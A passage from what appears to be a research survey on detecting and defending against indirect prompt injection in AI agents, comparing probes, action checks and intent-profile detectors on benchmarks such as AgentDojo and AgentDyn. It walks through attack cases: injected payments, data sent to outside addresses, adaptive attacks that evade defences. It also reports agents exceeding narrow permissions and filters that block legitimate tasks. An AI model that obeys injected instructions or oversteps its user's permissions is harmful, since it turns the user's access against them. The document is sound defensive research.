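Gupta and Tembey's 0.949 also comes from single prompts, not from agents working through a task. Kawasaki and Lee (2026, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*) tested Attention Tracker on the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo and found it did little better than guessing on most of the models they used. They attribute this to long, structured tool results. A long bank statement can draw the model's attention away from the user's request even if it contains no injection.

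Their test used only 51 samples, and the five models all date from 2024 and have at most about 9 billion parameters. Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier that gives each attention head its own weight. It generally improved detection on agent benchmarks, but transferring it from other data to AgentDojo remained difficult. Anyone who wants to use attention to protect an agent should therefore collect examples from that agent's own tools, including long harmless results.

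### Recognising an injection without resisting it

A model can also register an attack and carry it out anyway. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection that their probe detected. They had GPT-5.4 classify each turn based on Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action.

- In 47.0% of the turns, the reasoning recognised the risk but the model did not defend itself successfully. In some of these turns it carried out or prepared the attacker's task.
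- In 30.9%, the reasoning did not mention the risk at all.
- In the remaining 22.1%, the model decided to resist and acted safely.

When the model resisted at that turn, the attack went on to fail 92.9% of the time. But the model resisted there in fewer than half of the failed attacks, so an attack can also fail without visible resistance.

The turns came from some of the hardest AgentDojo settings, and Qwen3-8B is a small model that is unusually easy to attack. In the main test runs, attacks succeeded against it in 24.1% of the cases where it encountered an injection, compared with 0.4% for the much larger GLM-5.2. Yet probes could detect exposure about equally well in both models, so the difference in attack success seems to come from what each model does with the information.

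Dong and colleagues used this finding to build a defence. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the defence starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the model has just read untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. The reminder stays active for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo settings, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

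The probe was useful because reminding the model at every turn interfered with normal work. Qwen3-8B's utility on clean tasks was 65.6% without the defence, 54.3% with a reminder at every turn, and 69.1% when the probe triggered the reminders. The larger Qwen3.5-27B lost a little utility even with the probe, falling from 92.4% to 89.7%.

In one of the remaining failures, a user asked for a well-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The agent began its reasoning with the reminder, correctly identified the task and chose a restaurant. It then wrote a tool call that emailed the user's request and the restaurant details to an outside address, as the attacker wanted. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the agent was safe.

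The probes also detected exposure under two adaptive attacks, with an AUROC of at least 0.956. But neither attack was optimised against the probes, so an attacker who can test against them may do better.

### Who can use these detectors

All these methods need more than the text of the model's final answer:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| IntentGuard | The model's written reasoning, and the ability to insert text into it |
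| Attention Tracker, Rennervate, BASIS | Attention |
| PIShield, exposure probes, role probes | Activations |

An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can have all of this. It can choose IntentGuard if the model reasons in writing, or train a probe with a fairly small set of examples. The exposure probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 with 256 training examples. Each probe is specific to one model, though. The best layer was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3, so replacing the model means choosing a layer and training the probe again.

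The company that runs a closed model has this access, but its customers usually receive only text. Dong and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic already use activations to detect requests about harmful topics. Customers would depend on such companies to offer similar monitoring for prompt injection. A buyer whose agent runs on a closed model should therefore ask any vendor of an "internal signal" detector which model's internals it reads.

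The detector may be reading a different model from the one that runs the agent. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B process transcripts from agents that ran on other models, then applied a probe trained for Qwen3-8B. It detected exposure to injections about as well as the probes trained for those other models. A customer could likewise run a small open model alongside an agent that uses a closed one. This would show whether the content contains an injection, but not whether the closed model is about to obey it.

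## Comparing the agent's actions with its task and purpose

A detector can also compare a tool call the model has written with what the user asked for, or with what the operator deployed the agent to do. These checks detect whether an injection has succeeded, rather than whether one is present. Most need only the agent's messages and tool calls, so customers of closed models can use them too.

### Asking a second model whether the action fits

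The most direct method is to ask a second language model whether the agent's behaviour matches the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues released one such check, AlignmentCheck, alongside Prompt Guard 2. AlignmentCheck reads the request and the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and its prompt includes a few examples of how to judge them. It raises an alert if the agent seems to have changed its goal.

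Suppose a user wants a five-day beach holiday for under $2,000, and a travel site contains a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger. AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has stopped planning the trip and started summarising the chat, before the agent sends anything. The check uses a large model, so it takes more compute than a small classifier.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, split the comparison into smaller parts. A language model first extracts the user's instructions, t₁, t₂ and so on. It then extracts each instruction e from the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and scores from 0 to 1 how much e contributes to each of the user's instructions. The total is:

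C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

Task Shield treats e as misaligned if the total is zero. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score even though it books nothing. If the user asked for an email to Alice, sending it to Bob contributes nothing. Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent of the user's task so the agent can try again.

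On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. Utility rose from 50.1% to 69.8% under attack and from 69.1% to 73.2% without attacks. However, Task Shield makes extra calls to a language model for every message. Jia and colleagues say the cost of these calls limited them to one benchmark and one family of models, and they name adaptive attacks as a weakness.

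A small model trained for the job takes less compute to run. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that checks each tool call before it runs. It was trained on generated agent runs that were identical up to one risky step and then split into a safe and an unsafe version. Because the conversation before that step was the same, the model had to judge the action itself. After the first stage of training, it blocked too many safe actions, so the second stage gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, it was judging less accurately. On AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77%, while utility fell by 2.8 points.

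### Repeating the step without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the agent's behaviour instead of using another model to judge its actions. An action that serves the user should depend on what the user asked for, so MELON removes the request and checks whether the agent still takes the same action.

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual.
2. The software gives the same model all the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one: to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
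3. The software stores every tool call that the model makes in this second run.
4. It converts the proposed call and the stored calls into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and raises an alert if the similarity between any two exceeds 0.8.

In the inbox attack, the user asked only for a summary. If the agent tries to send tax documents both with and without that request, the instruction to send them probably came from an email. The software keeps earlier calls from the run without the request, because that run has no user task to finish first and may reach the attacker's task several steps sooner. For emails, it compares only the recipients, so different wording does not hide a match.

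An alert requires a match between the tool calls in the two runs, which suggests that the original agent also obeyed what it found. A tool call in the second run alone is not enough, because in that run the model is following a neutral request to obey whatever it finds.

MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls, although the two runs can be done in parallel. With GPT-4o, it lowered the average success rate across four attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. Utility under attack fell from 69.1% to 58.8%, partly because MELON ends the whole run when it raises an alert. Utility without attacks fell from 80.4% to 68.0%.

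MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these tasks as real security risks, but a user who wanted the list done would still consider the alarm a failure.

### Measuring what caused the action

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the request and each tool result contributed to an action. It does this only for privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file, and skips ordinary searches and reading.

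A language model can assign a probability to any piece of text, including a tool call. CausalArmor removes one part of the context at a time and measures how much less likely the call becomes:

Δ(X) = [log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without X)] ÷ length of the call in tokens

X is either the user's request or one tool result. CausalArmor flags a tool result if:

Δ(tool result) > Δ(request) − τ

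The operator chooses the margin τ. At the default of zero, CausalArmor flags any tool result that influenced the call more than the request did. A higher value makes it stricter.

#### One payment, worked through

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and follow its instructions. The notice says the rent will go up by 100. It also contains an injected instruction to pay a stranger and include the account number of a friend the user recently had pizza with. The agent looks up recent transactions to find the friend's account number, then proposes the payment.

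The values below are invented for illustration and assume a call of 30 tokens.

| Part removed | Log-probability of the call | Drop | Drop per token (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | | |
| User's request | −9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Landlord's notice | −66 | 60 | 2.0 |
| List of transactions | −24 | 18 | 0.6 |

The agent might still make this payment without the request, but it would almost never make it without the notice. Both tool results score above 0.1, so CausalArmor flags both.

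A language model then cleans the flagged results. It receives the user's request and the name of the tool the agent wanted to use, with instructions to remove commands but keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the notice, because the agent may already have accepted the payment as necessary. The agent then chooses its next action again. In the published example, it updated the rent.

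The legitimate rent update also depends on the notice, the only place the increase appears, so CausalArmor might flag that too. The user would lose some time but could still finish the task if the cleaned notice kept the amount.

#### Cost and results of CausalArmor

Providers of closed models often don't supply the probabilities this method needs. CausalArmor therefore calculates them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, which processes all versions of the context in one batch. This assumes the smaller model responds to the removals much as the agent's own model would.

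For an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5–9%, depending on the attack, to about 0.1% or less. When there were no attacks, it made tasks take 22% longer and lowered utility from 92.8% to 86.6%. Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor in a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and rewrite product data, and the attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%.

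In theory, an attacker could spread the influence over so many tool results that none stands out. Kim and colleagues think this is difficult in ordinary language, but still recommend using CausalArmor as one of several layers of defence.

#### AttriGuard: weakening the content instead of removing it

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of an action without using probabilities. It keeps the user's request and rewrites the tool results to make them less able to direct the agent. A language model turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions of what the text says. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..."

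The agent then repeats its latest step, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results. AttriGuard compares the original call with the calls in this rerun:

1. If the rerun does not use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.
2. If the rerun uses the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead.
3. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request.

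MELON and AttriGuard therefore interpret their reruns in opposite ways. MELON flags a call that still occurs without the user's request, while AttriGuard flags a call that disappears when the content loses its force.

The agent itself still works from the original text, because rewriting can lose details. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, making the agent work only from rewritten results lowered its utility from 70.6% to 61.8%.

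AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo to zero or nearly zero on all four models. Utility without attacks barely changed in most settings, but for Llama 3.3 70B it fell by roughly 20% on travel tasks. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each call can trigger a false alarm.

He and colleagues then gave an adaptive attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The table shows the attack success rates for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

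| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

With 500 attempts, MELON's figure rose to 90.2%, while AttriGuard's stayed the same. A buyer who saw only the first column would have no reason to prefer AttriGuard to MELON.

AttriGuard was also slower than MELON. In runs with attacks, the average task took 11.5 seconds without a defence, 16.6 with MELON and 32.4 with AttriGuard. An operator could limit this delay by running AttriGuard only before actions that are hard to undo.

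### Comparing the action with the agent's purpose

The methods so far mostly judge an action by the user's request, so they are unlikely to flag an email-sorting agent that writes a legal contract because a user asked for one. In the Microsoft study *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (November 2026) instead judge actions by the purpose the agent was deployed for.

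#### Trusted intent and the Intent Profile

The study uses three sources of trusted intent, in descending order of authority: the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's design. Microsoft's guide to governing agents has the same layers in the same order. A lower source can fill a gap left by a higher one, but cannot allow what a higher one prohibits. The user's request is not a trusted source, because it is one of the things the detector has to judge. Copty and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the trusted documents, but not that the documents are complete or consistent.

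A language model condenses these documents into an Intent Profile with five parts. The right-hand column shows what a profile for Priya's email agent might contain.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's mission and what counts as success | Keep project email in order and get invoices to the accounts department |
| Functions | The tasks and workflows it may carry out | Sort and summarise messages, forward invoices |
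| Tools | Which tools it may use, and under what conditions | Forward a message only if it contains an invoice |
| Data | Which information it may use, and for what | Use Priya's inbox for project work only |
| Boundaries | What it must not do, and when to refuse or ask | Ask Priya before using an address that is not on the accounts list |

#### Intent drift

Let C(a, h, P) equal 1 if action a, taken in context h, is consistent with profile P, and 0 otherwise. A run preserves the agent's intent if C = 1 for every action; otherwise, the agent drifts. Actions include tool calls, answers, plans and changes to memory.

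A hostile instruction does not count as drift if the agent ignores it, but a permitted action can count if its purpose is wrong. For example, Priya's agent is allowed to read her whole inbox, but using that access to compile a file on a colleague's private life would be drift. Copty and colleagues treat C as an ideal that detectors can only approximate.

#### Four classes of request

The study also sorts requests, together with their context, into four classes. A detector works down this list and stops at the first description that fits:

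1. **Malicious:** the request has an explicit attack objective, such as unauthorised access.
2. **Abusive:** someone is deliberately trying to use the agent for something outside its profile.
3. **Out of scope:** the request falls outside the profile, but nobody is trying to misuse the agent.
4. **Benign:** the request fits the profile.

Asking a travel assistant for another customer's bookings would be malicious. Asking it for help with a tax return would be out of scope, and disguising that request as part of a holiday plan would be abusive. The detector has to infer the user's aim to distinguish out-of-scope requests from abusive ones.

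The class also depends on the agent. Examining an injected instruction may be benign for a security agent, but trying to make a travel assistant follow the same instruction is malicious.

#### Classifying requests before the agent acts

To test this classification, Copty and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic samples. Software assigned each sample its correct class, and GPT-5.4 then wrote a request and context to match. Automatic checks and a second model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected 113 samples, which left 887 across 35 fictional agents. People reviewed 100 of these and found 98% correctly labelled.

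DeepSeek-V4-Pro then classified the samples with three different amounts of background. The measure is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

| What the classifier saw | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and its context only | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
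| The same, plus the original policies and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| The same as the first row, plus the Intent Profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The original documents raised macro-F1 by only 2 points, even though they contained the information used to build the profile. The profile added another 34 points. With the documents, the classifier labelled many out-of-scope requests as benign, and the profile corrected most of these errors. Pasting an operator's existing policies into a detector's prompt may therefore not be enough.

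The 34-point gain may be smaller on real requests. The policies were short synthetic summaries, while a real company's rules are spread across many documents. Also, MAI-Thinking-1 both checked the samples and extracted the study's profiles, so the profiles may have matched the benchmark's labels unusually well.

#### Detecting drift in completed runs

In the second experiment, an undefended agent running on GPT-4o produced 10,536 usable AgentDojo runs, of which 2,480 were successful attacks, 7,959 were failed attacks and 97 had no attack. The detectors had to identify the successful attacks.

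All the detectors also used GPT-4o and scored each completed run from 0 to 1. Their input was the user's request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment, and the final answer. Precision and recall are for a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Run plus the agent's original configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
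| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Run plus the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile-based detector had the highest AUROC, but AlignmentCheck was much more precise at the fixed threshold. These rates imply that the profile-based detector caught about 50 more attacks than AlignmentCheck and raised about 640 more false alarms. Copty and colleagues prefer AUROC because the detectors' scores are not on a common scale. They also report that the profile-based detector did particularly well at low false positive rates, though an operator would have to choose a different threshold to benefit from this.

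AlignmentCheck's AUROC would have been about 0.95, level with the profile-based detector, if it had scored the attacks it missed at random. Its precision and recall imply that the attacks it caught scored above about 99% of the other runs, which accounts for an AUROC of about 0.90. The missed attacks added less than 0.01, so they must have scored below at least nine in ten of the other runs. The researchers modified AlignmentCheck, which normally answers yes or no, to give a score, and this may have contributed to the odd ranking.

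The experiment had only 97 runs without attacks, so it provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work. A detector that raised no false alarms in those runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. Precision would also be lower where successful attacks make up less than the 24% of runs seen here. The agent's model dates from 2024, and newer agents may go wrong in different ways.

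AgentDojo also treats every user request as legitimate, so it contains no abusive or out-of-scope requests. A profile should have its clearest advantage over AlignmentCheck on such requests, but the study tests them only with its synthetic samples.

#### Changing what the agent reads

The third experiment used the profile to prevent drift instead of detecting it. One version rewrote or blocked requests, conversation history and tool results that did not fit the profile. For each of the 887 samples, one model simulated the agent's response and another judged it. A response counted as a success if it fully completed a benign request or completely refused any other request.

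| Protection | Average | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 78% | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Profile-based rewriting | 85% | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |

The profile did no better than DataFilter on malicious requests, so its gain came almost entirely from requests outside the agent's role. Another version, which put the profile's limits into the system prompt, averaged 83%, only slightly ahead of two other ways of strengthening the prompt (81% and 80%). No agent took any actions in this experiment, so the results show what an agent might say or plan.

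Using a profile need not take much computation. The operator creates it once for each agent, and again only when the agent's configuration or the company's policies change. Copty and colleagues suggest that a small, fast model could then check each request or run against the profile, but they have not tested this.

### What action checks miss

A check on tool calls cannot detect an attack that works through the agent's answer. Zhu et al. examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 worked this way, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. He et al. excluded such attacks from their tests. The profile-based detector reads the final answer, but it would need outside evidence to recognise a false claim.

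Harmful actions can also fit the task. Every adaptive attack that beat AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible way to find more information. Task Shield would probably let Priya's agent forward Tom's invoice for a similar reason, whereas a profile that includes the accounts list would not. The request is even less useful for judging actions when it leaves the choice of action to the content, as with a to-do list.

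Some harmful actions look too minor to check. CausalArmor normally ignores searching and reading, but an agent can leak data in an ordinary request to a web server, as in Lan and colleagues' experiment. Operators should treat any tool that contacts an outside server as privileged.

The AUROC of 0.949 comes from completed runs, when the agent may already have sent the tax documents. Checking each call before it runs can prevent this, but the detector then has to decide without seeing what the agent does next. A later check is still useful when someone can reverse the action, such as by cancelling a scheduled payment or deleting a false memory before the next conversation.

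## Telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a lamp. The shop's checkout page says "Please log in first", and the agent must log in to finish the purchase. If the same words appear next to a link in a customer's review, following the instruction could give the user's password to a stranger. A detector that checks only the wording cannot distinguish the two instructions.

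*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to argue that the same instruction can be trustworthy in one place and malicious in another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that legitimate evidence also changes an agent's behaviour, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show that a text is malicious. A detector such as CausalArmor can trace an action to a web page, but a separate check is needed to establish whether the page should have been allowed to cause it.

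### Four pairs with the same wording

In each row below, the agent reads the same words twice and should follow them only once.

| What differs | The words | Follow | Do not follow | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "Please log in first" | On the shop's checkout page | In a customer's review | Who wrote that part of the page |
| Authority | "The department head has approved this refund" | She approved it | She did not | The company's record of approvals |
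| User's request | "An automated reply confirming receipt is fine" | The user asked the agent to confirm receipt of contracts | The user asked for a summary | What the user asked for |
| Agent's purpose | "Please move our delivery to Friday" | The company deployed the agent to manage deliveries | The company deployed it only to sort email | What the operator deployed the agent to do |

The browser software often has the fact that decides the log-in pair, which is what part of the page is a review. That information is lost if the model receives the page as one block of text. A mail gateway usually lacks the facts that decide the last two pairs. The refund pair is the hardest because its two emails are identical and the deciding fact is in neither.

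Test cases can also leave it unclear whether an instruction is malicious. One AgentDojo attack places its instruction in the main text of a personal website owned by a character called Dora. Li and colleagues object that a defence cannot determine whether Dora wrote it herself. On the equivalent page in AgentDyn, the attacker can write only in an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy in real life.

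### Testing pairs of emails

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One email in each pair claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains wording typical of an attack.

Given only the email, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 distinguished the two versions with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing. Prompt Guard 2's result is unsurprising because Meta designed it to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions. A classifier trained to detect claims of permission would probably do better on this test, but it would also flag every true claim.

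The researchers then gave the emails to agents, with a user request for either a summary or replies. When the user asked only for a summary, the agents should not have replied to any emails, but Llama 3.3 70B replied to 50% of the neutral emails and 54% of those claiming permission. Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to 85% and 88%. When the user did ask for replies, both models sent them at least 97% of the time. The false claim of permission therefore mattered much less than the agents' general failure to stay within the limits of the request. The system prompt may have contributed, since it allowed the agent to act whenever it judged this appropriate.

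### AgentDyn: tasks that need outside instructions

A defence can do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, because the tasks rarely require following one. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They designed AgentDyn, published in February 2026, so that this shortcut would fail.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, split equally between shopping, managing software on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan as it goes and to read at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may send a one-time code by email and ask for it before approving a payment, or GitHub may ask a new collaborator to click a link. The tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo.

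As in AgentDojo, the researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

20 × 9 (shopping) + 20 × 9 (GitHub) + 20 × 10 (daily life) = 560 attack cases.

They tested ten defences. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. Spotlighting marks tool results as untrusted. Tool Filter, CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT restrict what the agent may do, using a plan or policy based on the user's request. Progent and DRIFT can adjust that plan or policy during the task.

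| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
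| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

The ProtectAI filter stopped almost every attack, but it also stopped the agent from completing any tasks. Prompt Guard 2 left normal work intact but let 27% of attacks succeed. The agent completed four more of the 60 tasks with Prompt Guard 2 than with no defense, but this difference is probably due to chance. Under attack, its utility fell to 21% because the software discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed, whenever it found an injection.

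#### Measuring the cost of over-defence

The loss of utility when nobody is attacking gives a simple measure of over-defence:

cost = utility without the defence − utility with it

PIGuard reduces the share of tasks completed from 53.3% to 10.0%, a drop of 43.3 percentage points, or 26 of the 60 tasks. DRIFT reduces it by 23.3 points. Researchers who helped develop PIGuard and DRIFT also worked on AgentDyn, so these results are unfavourable to their own defences.

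Li and colleagues attribute the filters' losses to confusion between helpful and malicious instructions. Formatting may also have contributed. AgentDyn keeps web pages in HTML, and Liu found that removing markup from harmless files greatly reduced PIGuard's false alarms. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, so a filter has more chances to make a mistake.

#### Older models and weak attacks

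AgentDyn's main results come from four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues chose them because newer models had probably seen the standard attack template in training, which would hide weaknesses in the defences. They also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models and that AgentDyn mainly tests utility.

Their additional results show how much this matters:

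| Model | Utility, undefended | Utility with PIGuard | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 10.0% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 13.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

PIGuard stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from completing 35 of the user's 60 tasks and reduced successful attacks from five to four out of 560. Some attacks tailored to the scenarios worked slightly better on undefended agents, but they succeeded at most 5.6% of the time on the three newer models tested. Stronger attacks might make a filter more valuable, but they would not reduce the number of tasks lost to it.

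For all these figures, the researchers instructed the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents had often stopped to ask. AgentDyn therefore does not measure how well a defence works when it can ask the user a question.

#### A similar test with newer models

Mavali, Pape and colleagues tested newer models in *No More, No Less* (May 2026), using computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They took 89 existing tasks, removed a necessary detail from each user's request and put it in a file or command output that the agent would probably read. They placed a harmless but irrelevant instruction beside it. In one task, the agent had to repair a database. The necessary detail was a description of the damage, and the irrelevant instruction was to save the computer's system version in a file.

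The score multiplies two rates:

task alignment = share of tasks solved after seeing the useful note × share of irrelevant instructions ignored

The first rate covers only tasks that the agent could solve with the full request. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 × 0.27, or 23%, because it usually did both things. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9%. A model's skill at the tasks was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would ignore irrelevant instructions.

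All six defences the researchers tried made agents follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but often removed the useful notes too. With GPT-5.4 mini, a filter called SIC cut the share of irrelevant instructions followed from 65% to 3%, but also cut the share of tasks solved from 36% to 1%. Task Shield did much better with the same model, with 7% of irrelevant instructions followed and 33% of tasks solved, but not with the other two models tested. It relies on the agent's own model to judge relevance, so it may work only when that model judges well.

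### AutoDojo: how much the user leaves open

Outside instructions are harder to judge when the user's request is less specific. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this by sorting user tasks into three groups. The table shows attack success rates for undefended agents in three AgentDojo environments, using the standard fixed attack.

| What the request specifies | Example | Tasks (attack cases) | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
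|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action and details | Change my address to the one given here | 17 (127) | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Action only | Pay the bill in this file | 36 (238) | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Neither | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 4 (24) | 87.5% | 83.3% |

AutoDojo also has an automated attacker that revises its injections over six rounds, using only the number that succeeded as feedback. With GPT-4o mini, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but only 72% of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks succeeded in 54% of cases where the user's request left the action open, compared with 17% where it specified everything. Ma and colleagues explain that once the content is allowed to determine the action, an attack can look like ordinary data, which a filter for instructions will miss.

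The highest rate comes from only four tasks, and the groups also contain different environments. Most of the fully specified cases come from the travel environment, which has no tasks that leave the action open. But the banking environment has all three kinds of task, and the same order appears there. Adaptive attacks on an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 67% of cases (6 of 9) for the least specific tasks, 23% for the middle group and 14% for the most specific.

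Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, with mixed results. The pattern held for GitHub and shopping but not for daily life, where attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 66% of the time in every group. This may be because the agents, according to their logs, followed similar steps whatever the request and so encountered a similar number of injections.

Defences that restrict actions were an exception. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at 11% or less in every group on AgentDojo. ROPE checks where sensitive details, such as a payee, came from. Progent and DRIFT achieved their results on many open requests by allowing only tools that read information. An agent limited to these tools cannot send money to an attacker, but it also cannot carry out most to-do lists.

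On AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced utility by 18 points with GPT-4o mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7. On AgentDyn, Progent's utility fell below 7% with both models tested, and ROPE was the only defence that kept attack success low without a large loss of utility. Some of the same researchers worked on both ROPE and AgentDyn, so an independent test would be useful.

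### "Do what the email says"

When a user tells an agent to do what an email says, whoever wrote the email chooses the action, and the agent carries it out with the user's permissions. If the email says to send last year's accounts to an outside address, sending them is literally what the user requested.

This undermines any detector that compares actions with the request. Task Shield, for example, would classify every instruction in the email as contributing to the user's goal. MELON, by contrast, raises false alarms when the user did want the email's instructions carried out.

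Users who let an agent follow someone else's instructions rarely mean to let it follow all of them. Someone who trusts Tom to assign routine filing probably does not want Tom's email to authorise a bank transfer, and certainly does not want a stranger's message to authorise one because Tom forwarded it. *AgentWatcher* (2026) presents a detector with written rules for such cases. Under one rule, if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, no instruction in that email counts as an injection. This avoids many false alarms, but it lets the email direct the agent when the user only asked the agent to read it. A safer rule would exempt the email's instructions only if the user had asked the agent to act on the email, and would still limit which actions that request covers.

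Agents can also exceed a narrow permission on their own. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contains two requests. The user has authorised the first, such as updating a tracker, but not the second, which involves writing to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped writing to outsiders entirely.

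An agent's earlier dealings with a user's contact can also clarify what the contact is allowed to request. In another 300 scenarios, a user gave a contact permission to request one kind of action, and the contact then requested a different kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with the unpermitted request 30% of the time when it came first, and 7% when it followed a series of permitted ones. GPT-5.4's compliance fell less, from 36% to 24.5%. This history is useful only if it is genuine, because an attacker who can influence the early requests can change what looks normal.

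Delegating specific work is therefore better than telling an agent to follow whatever a document says. "Do the filing tasks in Tom's email, but ask me before sending anything outside the firm" takes a few more words, but it gives the agent and a detector something to check actions against.

### Three ways to decide

#### Distrust every outside instruction unless the user has marked it as trusted

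IntentGuard follows this rule, which Kang and colleagues call the only secure way to let an agent act on instructions it retrieves. With this simple rule, a detector does not have to guess anyone's motives. *PIShield* similarly looks for instructions in untrusted data, and concedes that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often unclear.

However, users cannot mark an instruction as trusted before they know it exists. Someone buying a lamp does not know that the bank will ask for a code halfway through. IntentGuard's alert mode can address this by asking the user when the instruction turns up. AgentDyn does not test this, since its agents were not allowed to ask the user questions. But if its tasks are typical, users would face at least one question per task, and they might soon approve everything without reading it.

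#### Judge the instruction by its source and context

Li and colleagues favour having agents judge instructions by the same clues that people use. For example, an official part of a website is more reliable than a review, and an email from GitHub's own domain is more reliable than one from a personal account. With these clues, the agent can follow a log-in notice without interrupting the user.

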